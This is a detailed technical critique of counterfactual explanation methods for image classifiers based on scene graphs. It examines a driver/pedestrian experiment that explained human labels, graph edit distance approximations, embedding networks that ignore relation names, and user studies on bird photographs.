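In this experiment, the researchers assigned the labels "driver" and "pedestrian" themselves when they sorted the photographs, so the method explained their labels, not those of a trained network. The 2023 paper says that they split the photographs manually, but it doesn't state this consequence. Readers could easily assume that this experiment explains a trained classifier, because the other three in the paper do.

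Dimitriou and colleagues write that the images were "manually classified by the authors; thus, we explain a non-neural classifier", and an appendix lists the classifier as "humans". This account is reliable because Filandrianos, Thomas and Stamou worked on both papers.

Dervakos's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Graph Based Explanation and Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (November 2023), reprints the chart with a caption about "flipping" the class from pedestrian to driver. The chart is in a section headed "Real World Images, State-of-the-art classifiers". That heading fits the bedroom classifier but could mislead readers about this result, because a few researchers, rather than a classifier, sorted the photographs.

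The method can use human labels because it only needs a function from images to class names, and a person labelling photographs provides one. But any conclusion is then about the person's labelling. The experiment shows that the method can recover, from automatically generated descriptions, a rule that people used to sort photographs. It doesn't show that any network uses riding, or even that any network can tell these drivers from these pedestrians.

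Having a network label the photographs instead would not necessarily have fixed this. If the network had given all 259 photographs the same labels as the researchers did, the chart would be identical, even if the network responded only to open road in the background. Readers can learn about a network from the chart only if the network labels some photographs differently from the researchers.

For example, imagine a network that looks for worn helmets and calls anyone who has one a driver. It would label a helmeted person next to a parked motorbike "driver", and someone riding without a helmet "pedestrian". Now take a person without a helmet standing near a motorbike and look for the closest photograph that this network labels "driver". With every edit costing 1, these are the distances:

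| Candidate photograph | Label from the helmet network | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Riding, no helmet | pedestrian | 1 |
| Standing near the motorbike, helmet on | driver | 2 |
| Riding, helmet on | driver | 3 |

The search would return the standing person with the helmet, and the edits would add a helmet but no riding. So the method could reveal that this network does not use riding, but only if the collection contains people wearing helmets next to parked vehicles. If every helmeted person in the collection is riding, the nearest "driver" is a helmeted rider, and riding appears in the explanation even though the network does not use it.

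Replacing the people with a network would have been feasible in 2023. Cityscapes treats "person" and "rider" as separate classes, and its *Dataset Overview* lists 5,000 street images with fine annotations and 20,000 with coarse ones. A network trained on them labels pixels rather than whole photographs, but a simple rule could convert its output, such as calling a photograph "driver" if rider pixels outnumber person pixels. The network would make mistakes on web photographs, and the method needs such mistakes.

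### How much a known answer helps

In most experiments with explanations, nobody knows the right answer. If the explanation is that a cat makes a bedroom look like a veterinarian's office, there is no list of the network's real reasons to check it against. This experiment has something close to such a list, because the researchers put people on vehicles in one class and people with parked vehicles in the other. A good explanation should therefore include riding, and anything else in it is suspect.

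The test could have failed if the generator had missed the riding in some of the driver photographs, because the search would then have favoured those photographs, as in the example with ten bad descriptions out of 190. It could also have failed if the descriptions had contained so many irrelevant objects that matching the backgrounds mattered more than matching the people. Riding still came out far ahead, so neither problem was bad enough to hide it. This is evidence that the whole procedure, from photograph to scene graph to rolled-up role to chart, can work on ordinary web images.

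The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because riding is so close to what defines a driver. Suppose the generator had recorded riding in every photograph that the researchers called "driver" and in none that they called "pedestrian". Every explanation would then have to add riding, and riding's importance score would be exactly 1, however the edits were weighted and whichever driver photographs the search chose. The score at the top of the chart therefore largely measures how well the generator's "riding" agrees with the researchers' "driver".

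A much simpler procedure is to take, for each role, the share of driver photographs that have it and subtract the share of pedestrian photographs that have it. Riding would presumably come first here too, without any edits, distances or matching.

The matching adds some protection against accidental differences between the classes. By the 2023 counts, motorbikes are in 67% of the driver photographs and 45% of the pedestrian ones, so subtracting would give "motorbike" a score of 22 percentage points (12 by the 2024 counts). The matching can avoid this because both classes contain both vehicles. If each person near a parked bicycle is matched with a cyclist as the nearest driver, and each person near a parked motorbike with a motorcyclist, then no edit adds or removes a motorbike and its score is 0. This is an advantage over counting, but the published result is about riding, which both procedures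 would detect.

A harder test would use a rule that is less easy to read off the descriptions. It could divide the same 259 photographs by whether anyone in them wears a helmet, so that "wear helmet" is the right answer and riding merely accompanies it. If the descriptions are accurate, every explanation from the class without helmets to the class with helmets has to add "wear helmet". Riding should score lower, because the nearest match for someone riding without a helmet is often someone riding with one. If riding still came first, that would suggest the chart is biased towards whatever the generator detects most reliably.

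This would still be a test on human labels. The CLEVR-Hans3 experiment with the grey cubes used a trained network and had a known answer. The network's poor test results confirmed that it had learned the flaw before anyone looked at the explanations. The thesis by Dervakos also uses these images, with ResNet34, a standard image network. But the answer in that experiment was the colour and size of an object, and finding it did not require a relation between two objects.

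The equivalent test for drivers and pedestrians would be to train a network on photographs in which every rider wears a helmet and no pedestrian does. If the network then misclassified riders without helmets as pedestrians, that would show, independently of the explanations, that it relies on helmets. The method would pass if it ranked "wear helmet" above "ride" for that network, and "ride" above "wear helmet" for a network trained on photographs in which helmets are equally common in both classes.

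## The same photographs described as full graphs

The rolled-up descriptions from 2023 list, for each object, only its outgoing arrows and the kind of thing each arrow points to. Dimitriou and colleagues reran the driver and pedestrian experiment with whole scene graphs because, they argue, rolling up discards details that an explanation can depend on.

### What rolling up loses

One of their examples is a picture of a person on a motorbike in a shop, with a second motorbike outside on the road. The shop is probably a dealership and the person a customer trying out the motorbike, so nobody is driving. If the person were on the motorbike on the road instead, and everything else stayed the same, they would be a driver.

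| | Person on the motorbike in the shop | Person on the motorbike on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Scene graph | (person, riding, motorbike 1), (motorbike 1, in, store), (motorbike 2, on, road) | (person, riding, motorbike 2), (motorbike 1, in, store), (motorbike 2, on, road) |
| Rolled up | {Person, ∃riding.Motorbike}, {Motorbike, ∃in.Store}, {Motorbike, ∃on.Road}, {Store}, {Road} | {Person, ∃riding.Motorbike}, {Motorbike, ∃in.Store}, {Motorbike, ∃on.Road}, {Store}, {Road} |

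In the graphs, the motorbikes are separate nodes, and the arrow from the person ends at one of them. The numbers are only there to tell the motorbikes apart on the page. The person's rolled-up label includes riding *some* motorbike, without specifying which one. The distance between the rolled-up descriptions is therefore 0, but turning one graph into the other takes two edits, deleting the riding arrow to one motorbike and inserting a riding arrow to the other.

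A longer label would also fix this. In description logic, ∃riding.(Motorbike ⊓ ∃in.Store) describes someone who rides a motorbike that is in a store, where ⊓ means "and". Dervakos and colleagues stop at one step, and each further step makes the labels longer and harder to compare.

Dimitriou and colleagues also argue that rolling up can hide a rider's missing helmet. Whether it does depends on which triples describe the helmet. If the graph contains (man, wearing, helmet), the helmet is part of the man's label, so a rider without one has a different label. But a scene graph generator may produce (man, has, head) and (helmet, on, head) instead. Suppose a picture shows a rider and a bystander, and one of them has a helmet on. The rolled-up description then contains two men with heads, one of them on a bike, and a helmet on some head, regardless of which man is wearing it. This matters in practice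 because (helmet, on, head) was one of the main triples in the rerun.

In the remaining example, which is about counting, the original photograph shows one man near one bicycle, and the two possible counterfactuals show a single cyclist and a race with ten cyclists. Because a set contains each label only once, both counterfactuals are described as {Man, ∃riding.Bicycle}, {Bicycle}. Both are one edit away from the original, from "near" to "riding". On the graphs, the single cyclist is still one edit away, but the race also requires nine more men, nine more bicycles and nine more arrows, for a total of 28 edits.

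The shop example is a better argument for graphs than this failure, which has little to do with relations. A list that can repeat a label would keep the count without any graph. The bedroom method of Filandrianos and colleagues seems to have worked that way, since one of its explanations added two people and two laptops in a single step.

### Measuring the distance between two graphs

The method started in a diploma thesis, Dimitriou (2022), *Scene Graph Retrieval for Counterfactual Explanations Using Graph Neural Networks*, which gives the standard definition of *graph edit distance*:

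$$\mathrm{GED}(G_1,G_2)=\min_{(e_1,\dots,e_k)\in P(G_1,G_2)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}c(e_i)$$

P(G₁, G₂) is the set of all sequences of edits that turn graph G₁ into G₂. Each edit e inserts, deletes or replaces a node or an arrow, and c(e) is its cost. The distance is the lowest total cost of any such sequence. As in the earlier methods, the costs come from WordNet.

If every edit counts as 1, the shortest sequence of edits for the two street photographs from the beginning is the same three edits as for the rolled-up descriptions. The two methods give different results only when a picture contains several objects of the same kind, or when renaming an object affects the labels of others.

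Computing the distance means deciding which object in one graph corresponds to which object in the other. This is easy for rolled-up labels, because the amount each pair adds to the distance doesn't depend on the other pairs. In a graph, it does. Pairing person with person adds nothing extra if the motorbikes at the ends of their riding arrows are also paired, but adds two edits if they aren't. Two graphs with ten objects each, about the average for the driver and pedestrian photographs, allow 3,628,800 complete pairings. The largest graph in that collection has 18 objects, and two graphs of that size allow more than six quadrillion.

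A clever search can skip most of these, but the problem is still NP-hard because, as Dimitriou explains, computing the distance includes checking whether one graph contains another. Suppose deletions add 0 to the distance and every other edit adds 1. The distance from a large graph to a small one is then 0 exactly when deleting parts of the large graph leaves the small one. A program that computed graph edit distances quickly could therefore quickly check whether a network of acquaintances contains a given number of people, say twenty, who all know one another, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Dimitriou notes that the problem is also APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within whatever percentage of the true distance a user chooses.

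In practice, Dimitriou and her later co-authors use an approximation without such a guarantee. It scores each pair of objects by how much the objects and their attached arrows differ, finds the pairing with the lowest total, as in the rolled-up method, and then uses that pairing to list the edits to the arrows. This takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of objects. The result can be too high but not too low, because every pairing gives a valid list of edits, though not always the shortest one. In the shop example, the procedure might pair the ridden motorbike in one picture with the ridden motorbike in the other. It would then have to delete and reinsert the arrows to the store and the road, which takes four edits instead of two.

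The thesis compares this approximation with exact distances on a sample of pairs from Visual Genome. The two differed by 5 or more for 16% of the pairs and by 20 or more for 1.5%. These errors are small next to the average distance of about 170, but a search for the nearest picture depends on the short distances. For one photograph of sheep, the four nearest pictures were at distances of 24, 48, 55 and 79. An error of 5 would not change that order, but an error of 20 could swap the second and third.

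### Replacing most of the comparisons with a network

Even the approximation is slow when a collection has many pairs. A collection of 500 photographs has 124,750 of them. Dimitriou and colleagues therefore compute the distance for only some pairs and train a graph neural network to estimate the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the approximate graph edit distance for about half of all pairs.
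2. Train the network to turn each scene graph into an *embedding*, a list of 2,048 numbers, so that the distances between embeddings match the graph edit distances.
3. For a given photograph, find the photograph in the target class with the most similar embedding.
4. Compute the actual edits between the two scene graphs, once.

(The paper writes the number of pairs in the first step as N/2, where N is the number of graphs. Read literally, that is 250 pairs for 500 graphs, but the appendix gives 70,000, or 56% of all pairs.)

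If h is the embedding of graph G and h′ that of graph G′, training minimizes the average of

$$\left(\lVert h-h'\rVert^2-\mathrm{GED}(G,G')\right)^2$$

over the training pairs. The version printed in 2024 lacks the outer square. This must be a misprint, because the network could minimize the printed version by giving every graph the same embedding, and the thesis describes a mean squared error. A real mismatch remains in the third step. Training fits the straight-line distances between embeddings, but the search compares their directions (cosine similarity) and ignores their lengths. Two graphs that training has placed far apart can therefore still count as close neighbours.

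For one set of 500 Visual Genome graphs, computing all the distances took 13,982 seconds and training the network took 12,059, only 14% less. After training, finding a counterfactual takes a fraction of a second, but looking one up in a finished table of distances is just as quick.

For the driver and pedestrian photographs, the network probably took more computation than it saved. Training it required distances for half of the collection's 33,411 pairs, or about 16,700. But to explain why a pedestrian isn't a driver, the method only has to compare pedestrians with drivers, and there are 69 × 190 = 13,110 such pairs. Calculating all of those distances directly would have taken only about half an hour at the speed of the Visual Genome runs.

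The same group has since looked for networks that need less computation. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) tested graph autoencoders, which learn embeddings by compressing graphs and reconstructing them, and so need no distances for training. Training on 500 graphs took under 2 minutes, compared with about 3 hours for the supervised network, but the autoencoders found the nearest graph less often. *SCENIR* (Chaidos et al., 2025) developed this approach further for image search. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose between plain sets of objects, rolled-up roles and full graphs, depending on how much computation is available.

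### What happens to the role labels

The formula that Dimitriou and colleagues print for their best-performing network raises a more serious problem. All their results come from networks with a single layer, for which the formula reduces to

$$h_G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(u_i+\sum_{j\in N(i)}u_j\Big)$$

Here n is the number of objects, N(i) is the set of objects connected to object i, and uᵢ is a vector for the name of object i. These vectors come from GloVe, a published collection in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The formula uses the names of the objects and the connections between them, but not the names of the roles.

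Take a picture with just a person and a motorbike, and call their vectors p and m. If the person is riding the motorbike, each object has the other as its neighbour, and the embedding is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p+m)+(m+p)\big]=p+m$$

If the person is standing beside the motorbike, the neighbours are the same and the embedding is again p + m. Counting connections in only one direction would change the result, but in the same way for both pictures.

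The formula loses more than the role names. Each object's vector enters the sum once for the object itself and once for each of its neighbours, so the embedding is just a weighted average of the object names, in which well-connected objects count for more. This has consequences for the examples that were supposed to show the advantage of graphs (s, r and b are the vectors for store, road and bicycle):

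| Pair of pictures | Graph edit distance, each edit costing 1 | Embedding of both pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person riding a motorbike, person beside it | 1 | p + m |
| Person on the shop motorbike, person on the road motorbike | 2 | (2p + 5m + 2s + 2r) / 5 |
| One cyclist, ten cyclists | 27 | p + b |

In addition to applying the printed formula, a working network multiplies the vectors by learned weights, and in the thesis it also sets negative numbers to zero before averaging over the objects. With connections in both directions, setting negative numbers to zero could separate the two shop pictures. It couldn't separate riding from standing beside, because the two graphs are the same input. It also couldn't separate one cyclist from ten, because the average of ten identical pairs is the same as the average of one.

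Other evidence supports this reading of the formula. The thesis describes how to choose starting vectors for the objects but mentions none for the roles. *Through the PRISm* (Georgoulopoulos, Chaidos and colleagues, 2025), which Dimitriou co-authored, lists the 2024 method among several whose networks "often do not natively incorporate rich edge features". So unless the released code departs from the published description, role names affect the explanations only through the distances used for training and the edits computed at the end.

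The training distances can't make up for the missing input, because no choice of weights will give different embeddings to two graphs that differ only in a role name. At most, the network can learn which objects tend to accompany a role. If people on roads are usually riding and people in stores usually aren't, it can use "road" and "store" as stand-ins for the role, which is the kind of shortcut that explanations are supposed to expose in a classifier.

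This is less of a problem for drivers and pedestrians than one might expect. A search that starts from a person beside a motorbike can only return photographs from the driver class, and someone is riding in nearly all of them. The edits computed on the full graphs then include "riding" if the generator recorded it in the retrieved photograph.

Ignoring the role names may even help when the correct ones are missing. An exact search favours driver photographs whose descriptions have "near" where they should have "riding". A search that treats the two roles as the same doesn't favour those photographs for that reason.

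The race and the single cyclist have the same embedding despite their different numbers of cyclists, so the search may well return the race, and the user then gets 28 edits where one would have been enough. An easy remedy would be to use the network to select the ten best candidates for each pedestrian, compute the graph edit distance to each, and keep the closest. For 69 pedestrians this takes 690 calculations.

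### A network that does use role labels

PRISm, the system that Georgoulopoulos and colleagues built for finding similar images, puts the role names back in. Before object i receives information from its neighbour j, a small network combines the vector for the neighbour's name with a vector for the role that connects them:

$$\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([\,z_j \,\Vert\, z_{ij}\,]\big)$$

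MLP is the small network, and the double bar joins the two vectors end to end. A motorbike now contributes different information to a person's vector depending on whether the person is riding it or standing beside it. PRISm does this in the first of its three layers, and the later layers pass the result on.

The measured benefit of the role-aware layer is very small. Georgoulopoulos and colleagues tested PRISm on a collection of everyday photographs with scene graphs, scoring how good the top search result was on a scale where 100 is ideal. The full system scored 88.54, and 88.39 without the layer. A version that used no visual information scored 74.09 with the layer and 73.70 without it. Removing the part that processes the image as a whole lowered the full system's score much more, from 88.54 to 83.21.

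Roles may still matter for telling drivers from pedestrians. In everyday photographs, the relation can usually be inferred from the objects, so knowing it rarely helps on a benchmark made of such photographs. The scores also measure how similar people's captions for two images are, not the edit distance between the images' graphs. Even without the role-aware layer, PRISm uses role names in an earlier step that discards unimportant parts of the graph.

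The paper's examples are closer to the motorbike case. For a baseball player holding a bat, a standard graph network returned a picture with a "swinging" relation, while PRISm returned one with "holding". For a dog biting a skateboard, only PRISm, among the systems compared, found another picture with both a dog and a skateboard. But these are a few hand-picked cases. A fairer test would use pairs of pictures with the same objects in different roles and count how often each network ranks them correctly.

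PRISm also only finds images and doesn't explain classifications. But someone could train its role-aware layer on graph edit distances and use it in the 2024 method.

### The edits from pedestrian to driver

For the rerun, Dimitriou and colleagues kept the 259 photographs, the human labels and the scene graph generator. They combined the edits from "pedestrian" to "driver" in three ways: as whole triples, as roles alone and as objects alone.

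The triples match the chart from 2023 closely:

| | Rolled-up roles (2023) | Full graphs (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Being on the vehicle | "ride wheeled vehicle" added | (man, on, bike) added |
| Helmet | "wear helmet" added | (helmet, on, head) added |
| Seat | "have seat" removed | (seat, on, bike) removed |

Dimitriou and colleagues explain the helmets and the seat much as the 2023 paper did. Some other triples in the chart are too generic to be useful, which they attribute to errors in the automatic descriptions. They obtained similar edits from graphs based on captions.

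The edits often insert the roles "riding" and "on". Dimitriou and colleagues take the frequent "on" as further confirmation that driving involves sitting on a bike or motorbike. The count of "on" can't show this by itself, because adding (helmet, on, head) also inserts an "on". Whole triples are worth reporting because only the triples show that some of these insertions put a man on a bike.

Even (man, on, bike) doesn't reliably identify a driver, because the customer in the dealership is on a motorbike too. "Riding" comes closer to separating the two, but the shop example also uses "riding" for the customer, so the distinction there depends on the rest of the graph. A chart that counts single triples again loses the connection between the rider's motorbike and the store, because (person, riding, motorbike) and (motorbike, in, store) end up in separate bars. Keeping that connection would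 require counting larger pieces of the graph, and with 69 explanations most of those pieces would occur only once or twice.

The edits to objects alone were of little use. One frequent edit added wheels, although the vehicles in both classes have wheels. Dimitriou and colleagues concede that these edits are "not really meaningful according to human perception" and conclude that a person has to be the final judge of an explanation.

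They are right that wheels don't make anyone a driver, but the edit shows that the generator listed wheels more often in the retrieved driver photographs than in the pedestrian ones. Perhaps people standing beside a bicycle hide its wheels, or photographers tend to take riders from the side. A neural network trained on such photographs could learn to rely on visible wheels, and then "add wheels" would correctly explain its behaviour. Dismissing the edit is safe here only because people assigned the labels and nobody believes they did so by looking for wheels. Someone who judged an unknown classifier's explanations by common sense would throw out the edits that reveal a fault.

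It is also unclear whether the full graphs improved anything in this experiment. Dimitriou and colleagues say that the edits for individual photographs became more accurate because graphs record how many objects and relations there are. They give no figures for this on the 259 photographs, and the combined edits lead to the same conclusions as in 2023. One could test this directly by finding the nearest driver for each of the 69 pedestrian photographs, once with rolled-up roles and once with exact graph edit distances, and looking at the cases where the two methods disagree. They may rarely disagree if few of the photographs contain a second motorbike or rider.

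## Bird and everyday-scene tests of graph-based explanations

The evidence on whether full graphs explain better than simpler descriptions comes from tests with photographs of birds and everyday scenes, since the tests with driver and pedestrian photographs did not measure this. The evidence starts with a survey in which the most common answer was "can't tell".

Dervakos and colleagues ran the survey in 2023 with 33 people, using photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 200 species with annotations of each bird's parts and their colours, patterns and shapes. Participants saw one bird and two counterfactual photographs, one chosen by the object-based method and the other by a method with access to the network's layers. They had to say which was semantically closer to the first bird, ignoring posture and background. They answered "Can't tell" 50.42% of the time for one network,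 ResNet-50, and 62.67% of the time for another, VGG-16. The two methods had often found similar photographs, and sometimes the same one.

The paper concludes from this that its explanations are "understandable, and satisfactory to end-users". But participants compared photographs, and the survey did not ask whether they understood an explanation or found it satisfactory.

### Swapping regions inside the network

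The rival method comes from *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022). It takes a photograph I that the network assigns to one species and a photograph I′ that it assigns to another, and splits the network in two. The first part, f, turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each with a list of numbers describing one region. The second part, g, turns the grid into a probability for each species. The method then builds a mixed grid:

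$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

P rearranges the cells of the second photograph, a is 1 for every cell to be replaced and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps. The method makes the best swap, then repeats the search until g's output changes to the second species.

A search that only tries to change the classifier's prediction may replace a wing with a head. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore also use a separate network to estimate whether two cells show the same body part, and their search can take replacement cells from several photographs of the second species. On VGG-16, the swapped cells showed the same body part 35.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the earlier method they built on. The average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

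### Birds as graphs

CUB has no scene graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues built them from its annotations. A central node stands for the bird. Arrows labelled "has" lead from it to the bird's parts, and arrows labelled "colour", "shape" and so on lead from each part to its attributes. The graphs average 28.52 nodes and 27.52 arrows, a difference of one, as expected of a tree (a graph that branches but never loops back). The roles in this test, such as "has part" and "has colour", don't relate two separate things that could be arranged differently, as riding and wearing do.

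The graphs record which colour belongs to which part. Suppose one bird has a grey breast and black wings, and another has a black breast and grey wings. If parts and colours are listed separately in a set, both birds have the same set, {bird, breast, wings, grey, black}, so the distance between them is 0, while their graphs differ by two edits.

Rolling up roles would also distinguish these birds, since {Breast, ∃colour.Grey} and {Breast, ∃colour.Black} are different labels. For a single bird with one breast and one pair of wings, rolling up loses no information. But Dimitriou and colleagues state that the object sets in their bird and everyday-scene tests used no roles, so neither test compares graphs with the rolled-up descriptions from the 2023 driver experiment, which would have been a stronger baseline.

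These are the averages for the birds, with ResNet-50 as the classifier:

| | Pixel regions | Object sets | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node edits | 8.43 | 8.07 | 6.16 |
| Arrow edits | 4.70 | 3.66 | 4.34 |
| Total edits | 13.13 | 11.73 | 10.50 |
| Graph edit distance | 257.20 | 263.80 | 211.69 |
| Found the nearest photograph by graph edit distance | 2% | 2% | 19% |

The graph method needed about one edit fewer than object sets did. The saving came entirely from node edits, while the number of arrow edits went up. Part of the saving comes from avoiding obvious mismatches. For photographs of a Rusty Blackbird, object sets led to one photograph with extra birds and another showing only part of a bird.

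### The second survey

Dimitriou and colleagues expanded the survey in 2024, again with 33 people, this time engineering students aged 19 to 25 who knew nothing about bird species. The table includes the 2023 results for comparison:

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object sets or pixel regions, ResNet-50 (2023) | 34.93% | 14.65% | 50.42% |
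| Object sets or pixel regions, VGG-16 (2023) | 23.65% | 13.68% | 62.67% |
| Graphs or object sets (2024) | 48.86% | 19.32% | 31.82% |
| Graphs or pixel regions (2024) | 48.42% | 26.27% | 25.31% |

The paper doesn't state how many answers these percentages summarize, but the percentages and reported significance levels together fit 88 answers for graphs against object sets and 316 for graphs against pixel regions. In the first comparison, 43 answers would then favor graphs, 17 would favor object sets and 28 would be "can't tell". The reported significance levels seem to come from a test of whether the three options were equally popular, which isn't very informative because nobody would expect exactly a third of the answers to be "can't tell". Comparing the 43 with the 17 is more relevant. If people had no preference and the answers were independent, a split at least that uneven would come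 up about once in a thousand times. The answers weren't quite independent, since the same people answered several times, but the preference for graphs still looks real.

The size of the preference is harder to determine because the surveys' results are difficult to reconcile. On ResNet-50, people chose object sets over pixel regions 2.4 times as often as the reverse, and graphs over object sets 2.5 times as often. If such preferences multiplied, graphs should beat pixel regions by about 6 to 1. The actual ratio was 1.8 to 1, lower than the ratio for object sets over pixel regions. The surveys used different pairs of photographs and may have differed in other ways, so the results aren't contradictory, but they suggest that the ratios depend heavily on which birds people saw.

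The comparison with pixel regions is also somewhat unfair. The graph method searches for the most similar bird, whereas Vandenhende and colleagues choose the photographs of the second species at random. Their method then searches those photographs for useful regions. The highlighted regions are its explanation, but people in the survey compared only whole photographs.

### Teaching people to tell two species apart

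In a second experiment, Dimitriou and colleagues tested whether people could learn from the explanations. Participants first classified photographs of two unfamiliar species, called only "class A" and "class B", and could answer "I don't know". In the learning stage, they saw examples from both classes with scene graphs, in which colours marked the nodes to add, delete or replace to get from A to B. They then classified the first photographs again, without graphs or the "I don't know" option.

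One group of 17 people saw photographs and graphs during the learning stage and then classified 93.88% correctly. Another group of 16 saw only the graphs and scored 89.28%. The paper compares both results with 82.1% for the pixel-region method and concludes that people learn better from concepts than from pixels.

The 82.1% comes from the 2022 paper and was measured under different conditions. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 crowdworkers, used 155 pairs of species, explained VGG-16, and blurred everything outside the highlighted region so that people could learn only from the explanation. The 2024 experiment tested explanations of ResNet-50 on student volunteers. The 17 students saw whole, unblurred photographs of both species and could have learned a good deal from these without looking at the graphs. No group saw the photographs alone, so it is unclear how much the graphs contributed.

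The choice of 82.1% is also a little odd. It comes from photographs that Vandenhende and colleagues selected because their method matched body parts especially well on them, to test whether such matching helps people learn. On randomly chosen photographs, which they describe as the fair comparison, their method scored 80.5%, and two older methods scored 77.4% and 76.7%. Using 80.5% instead would have made the graphs look slightly better.

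The group without photographs provides the better evidence. These 16 people had never seen a labelled example of either species, yet they could match words such as "cone-shaped beak" to what they saw in the test. Guessing would score 50%, so their result is substantial for a written description. The comparison between groups is weaker evidence that photographs add anything. The groups differed by 4.6 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 3.5 points if individual scores had a standard deviation of about ten points.

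### Everyday scenes

Birds have fixed parts, so pictures of things that can be arranged in many ways are a fairer test of relations. Dimitriou and colleagues took two sets of 500 scene graphs from Visual Genome, one selected at random and the other selected to favour graphs with many relations and few unconnected objects. They used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the Places photographs. The counterfactual for each picture was the most similar picture that the classifier put in a different class.

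| | Dense graphs | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per graph | 7.25 | 14.57 |
| Relations per graph | 9.04 | 8.77 |
| Total edits, object sets | 12.20 | 19.67 |
| Total edits, graph method | 12.11 | 19.72 |
| Both methods chose the same picture | 75% | 73% |
| Graph edit distance where they differed, object sets | 128.67 | 186.77 |
| Graph edit distance where they differed, graph method | 122.41 | 180.67 |
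| Found the nearest picture by graph edit distance, object sets | 25% | 20% |
| Found the nearest picture by graph edit distance, graph method | 25% | 21% |

The totals are nearly equal, and on the random graphs the object sets needed slightly fewer edits. Dimitriou and colleagues argue that graph edit distance is more informative than the number of edits, because it counts replacing "man" with "woman" as a smaller change than replacing "man" with "helmet". By that measure, the graph method was 5% better on the dense graphs and 3% better on the random ones, but only in the roughly one quarter of cases where the two methods chose different pictures.

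The last two rows suggest that relations matter in everyday scenes. Comparing objects alone found the picture nearest by graph edit distance for only a quarter of the dense graphs. Comparing whole graphs therefore usually leads to a different picture, although some of the disagreement may come from how the two distances count repeated objects.

The graph method missed that picture just as often, because it searches with the network whose published formula ignores role names. The network computes a weighted average of object names, which is close to what the object sets contain. So the 75% is the overlap between object sets and a network that uses little more than objects. Measuring what relations contribute would require comparing the object sets with a direct search by graph edit distance. The evaluation already required computing those distances for all pairs.

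The examples in the paper fit this reading. For a picture of a surfer riding a board, the graph method found another man on a board, while the method using object sets found a man holding one. In the graph of the man holding the board, a cord connects to both him and the board. A network that gives extra weight to well-connected objects could reject this picture because of the cord, without any information about riding.

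### Why graph edit distance is a biased judge

Most of the scores that favour graphs measure how closely a method agrees with graph edit distance. A direct search by graph edit distance would score perfectly on this test for any classifier, even one that assigned labels at random. The test measures how well a method finds similar graphs, and the classifier only determines which pictures count as belonging to another class.

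The test also favours the graph network over its rivals. The network was evaluated on the same graphs it was trained on, so its training had already included more than half of the distances that determine the correct rankings. This is legitimate if the goal is only to explain images in a fixed collection, because the network is never applied to new ones. But the object sets and pixel regions had no such training, so their lower scores on this measure don't show that they are worse explanations.

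Dimitriou and colleagues defend graph edit distance because it covers both objects and relations, gives the same result every time and is accepted among researchers. These are reasonable grounds for using it to compare descriptions, but it is less certain that it matches people's preferences. On the birds, object sets scored slightly worse than pixel regions by this measure (263.80 against 257.20), yet people in the 2023 survey preferred object sets by more than two to one.

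### Newer methods

*SCENIR* (2025) removes part of this bias. Chaidos et al. trained an autoencoder on the graphs alone, without any graph edit distances, and tested it on 1,000 graphs that it had never seen. The graphs came from PSG, a more carefully curated version of Visual Genome. The table shows two ranking scores for finding counterfactuals, on scales where 100 means that the nearest graph always came first:

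| Method | Trained on | Score for the first result | Score for the position of the nearest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 graph method | graph edit distances | 7.0 | 10.67 |
| IRSGS, an older search method | similarity of captions | 8.9 | 14.96 |
| SCENIR | the graphs alone | 9.7 | 14.99 |

On new graphs, training on the distances used for scoring gave no advantage, and the 2024 method came last of these three. SCENIR's lead over IRSGS is small on the first score and negligible on the second. All the scores are low, so in most cases none of these methods ranked the nearest counterfactual first. SCENIR's clearer advantage is speed. The whole procedure took about 8 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for IRSGS and 3 hours for the 2024 method.

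However, SCENIR would not help tell the driver from the pedestrian, because its input, as Chaidos et al. define it, records which objects are connected but not the names of the connections. The 2024 method's input also leaves out these names.

SCENIR can't count cyclists either. It represents a whole graph by adding up the vectors of its objects, whereas the 2024 method averaged them. Chaidos et al. chose the sum to distinguish graphs better, but a sum differs from an average only in length, which SCENIR's search by cosine similarity ignores. Averaging would therefore give the same rankings.

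Dimitriou and colleagues tested *U-CECE* (2026) on the birds and on Visual Genome. It lets the user choose between object sets, rolled-up roles and full graphs. For full graphs, the user can also choose between a network trained on graph edit distances and an autoencoder. The network is more precise but works only on a fixed collection, while the autoencoder also works on new pictures.

They then asked people and vision-language models (AI models that take both images and text) to compare the counterfactuals from these networks with those from an exact search by graph edit distance. The networks' counterfactuals were equivalent in meaning and "often preferred over" the exact ones, which supports using the networks to avoid the long computation. The result also calls into question the earlier evaluations, which counted every departure from the exact search as an error. If people often prefer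 the departures, a method's score for agreeing with graph edit distance is a poor guide to their preferences.

### Predicting the bird or predicting the network

It matters that people can read these graphs and learn from them, but the participants' tasks did not involve the classifier. In the surveys they judged whether two birds were alike. In the teaching experiment they learned to tell two species apart, which a field guide could also have taught them. One of the combined explanations for the birds turns a Parakeet Auklet into a Least Auklet by deleting a "specialized" beak shape and adding a cone-shaped one. Dimitriou and colleagues note that this agrees with human perception. That agreement would be expected because people supplied the annotations, and the difference between the species would be the same even if the classifier made no use of beaks.

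They describe the teaching experiment as a test of whether people can anticipate the classifier's output. For most photographs, predicting the output can't be separated from recognizing the species, because the network is usually right. Vandenhende and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 82% of the CUB test photographs correctly. The other 18% can distinguish the two, because someone who had only learned the species would predict the wrong output. If people who had studied the explanations predicted the network's mistakes, calling a bird "class A" where the network wrongly does so, they would have learned something about the network.

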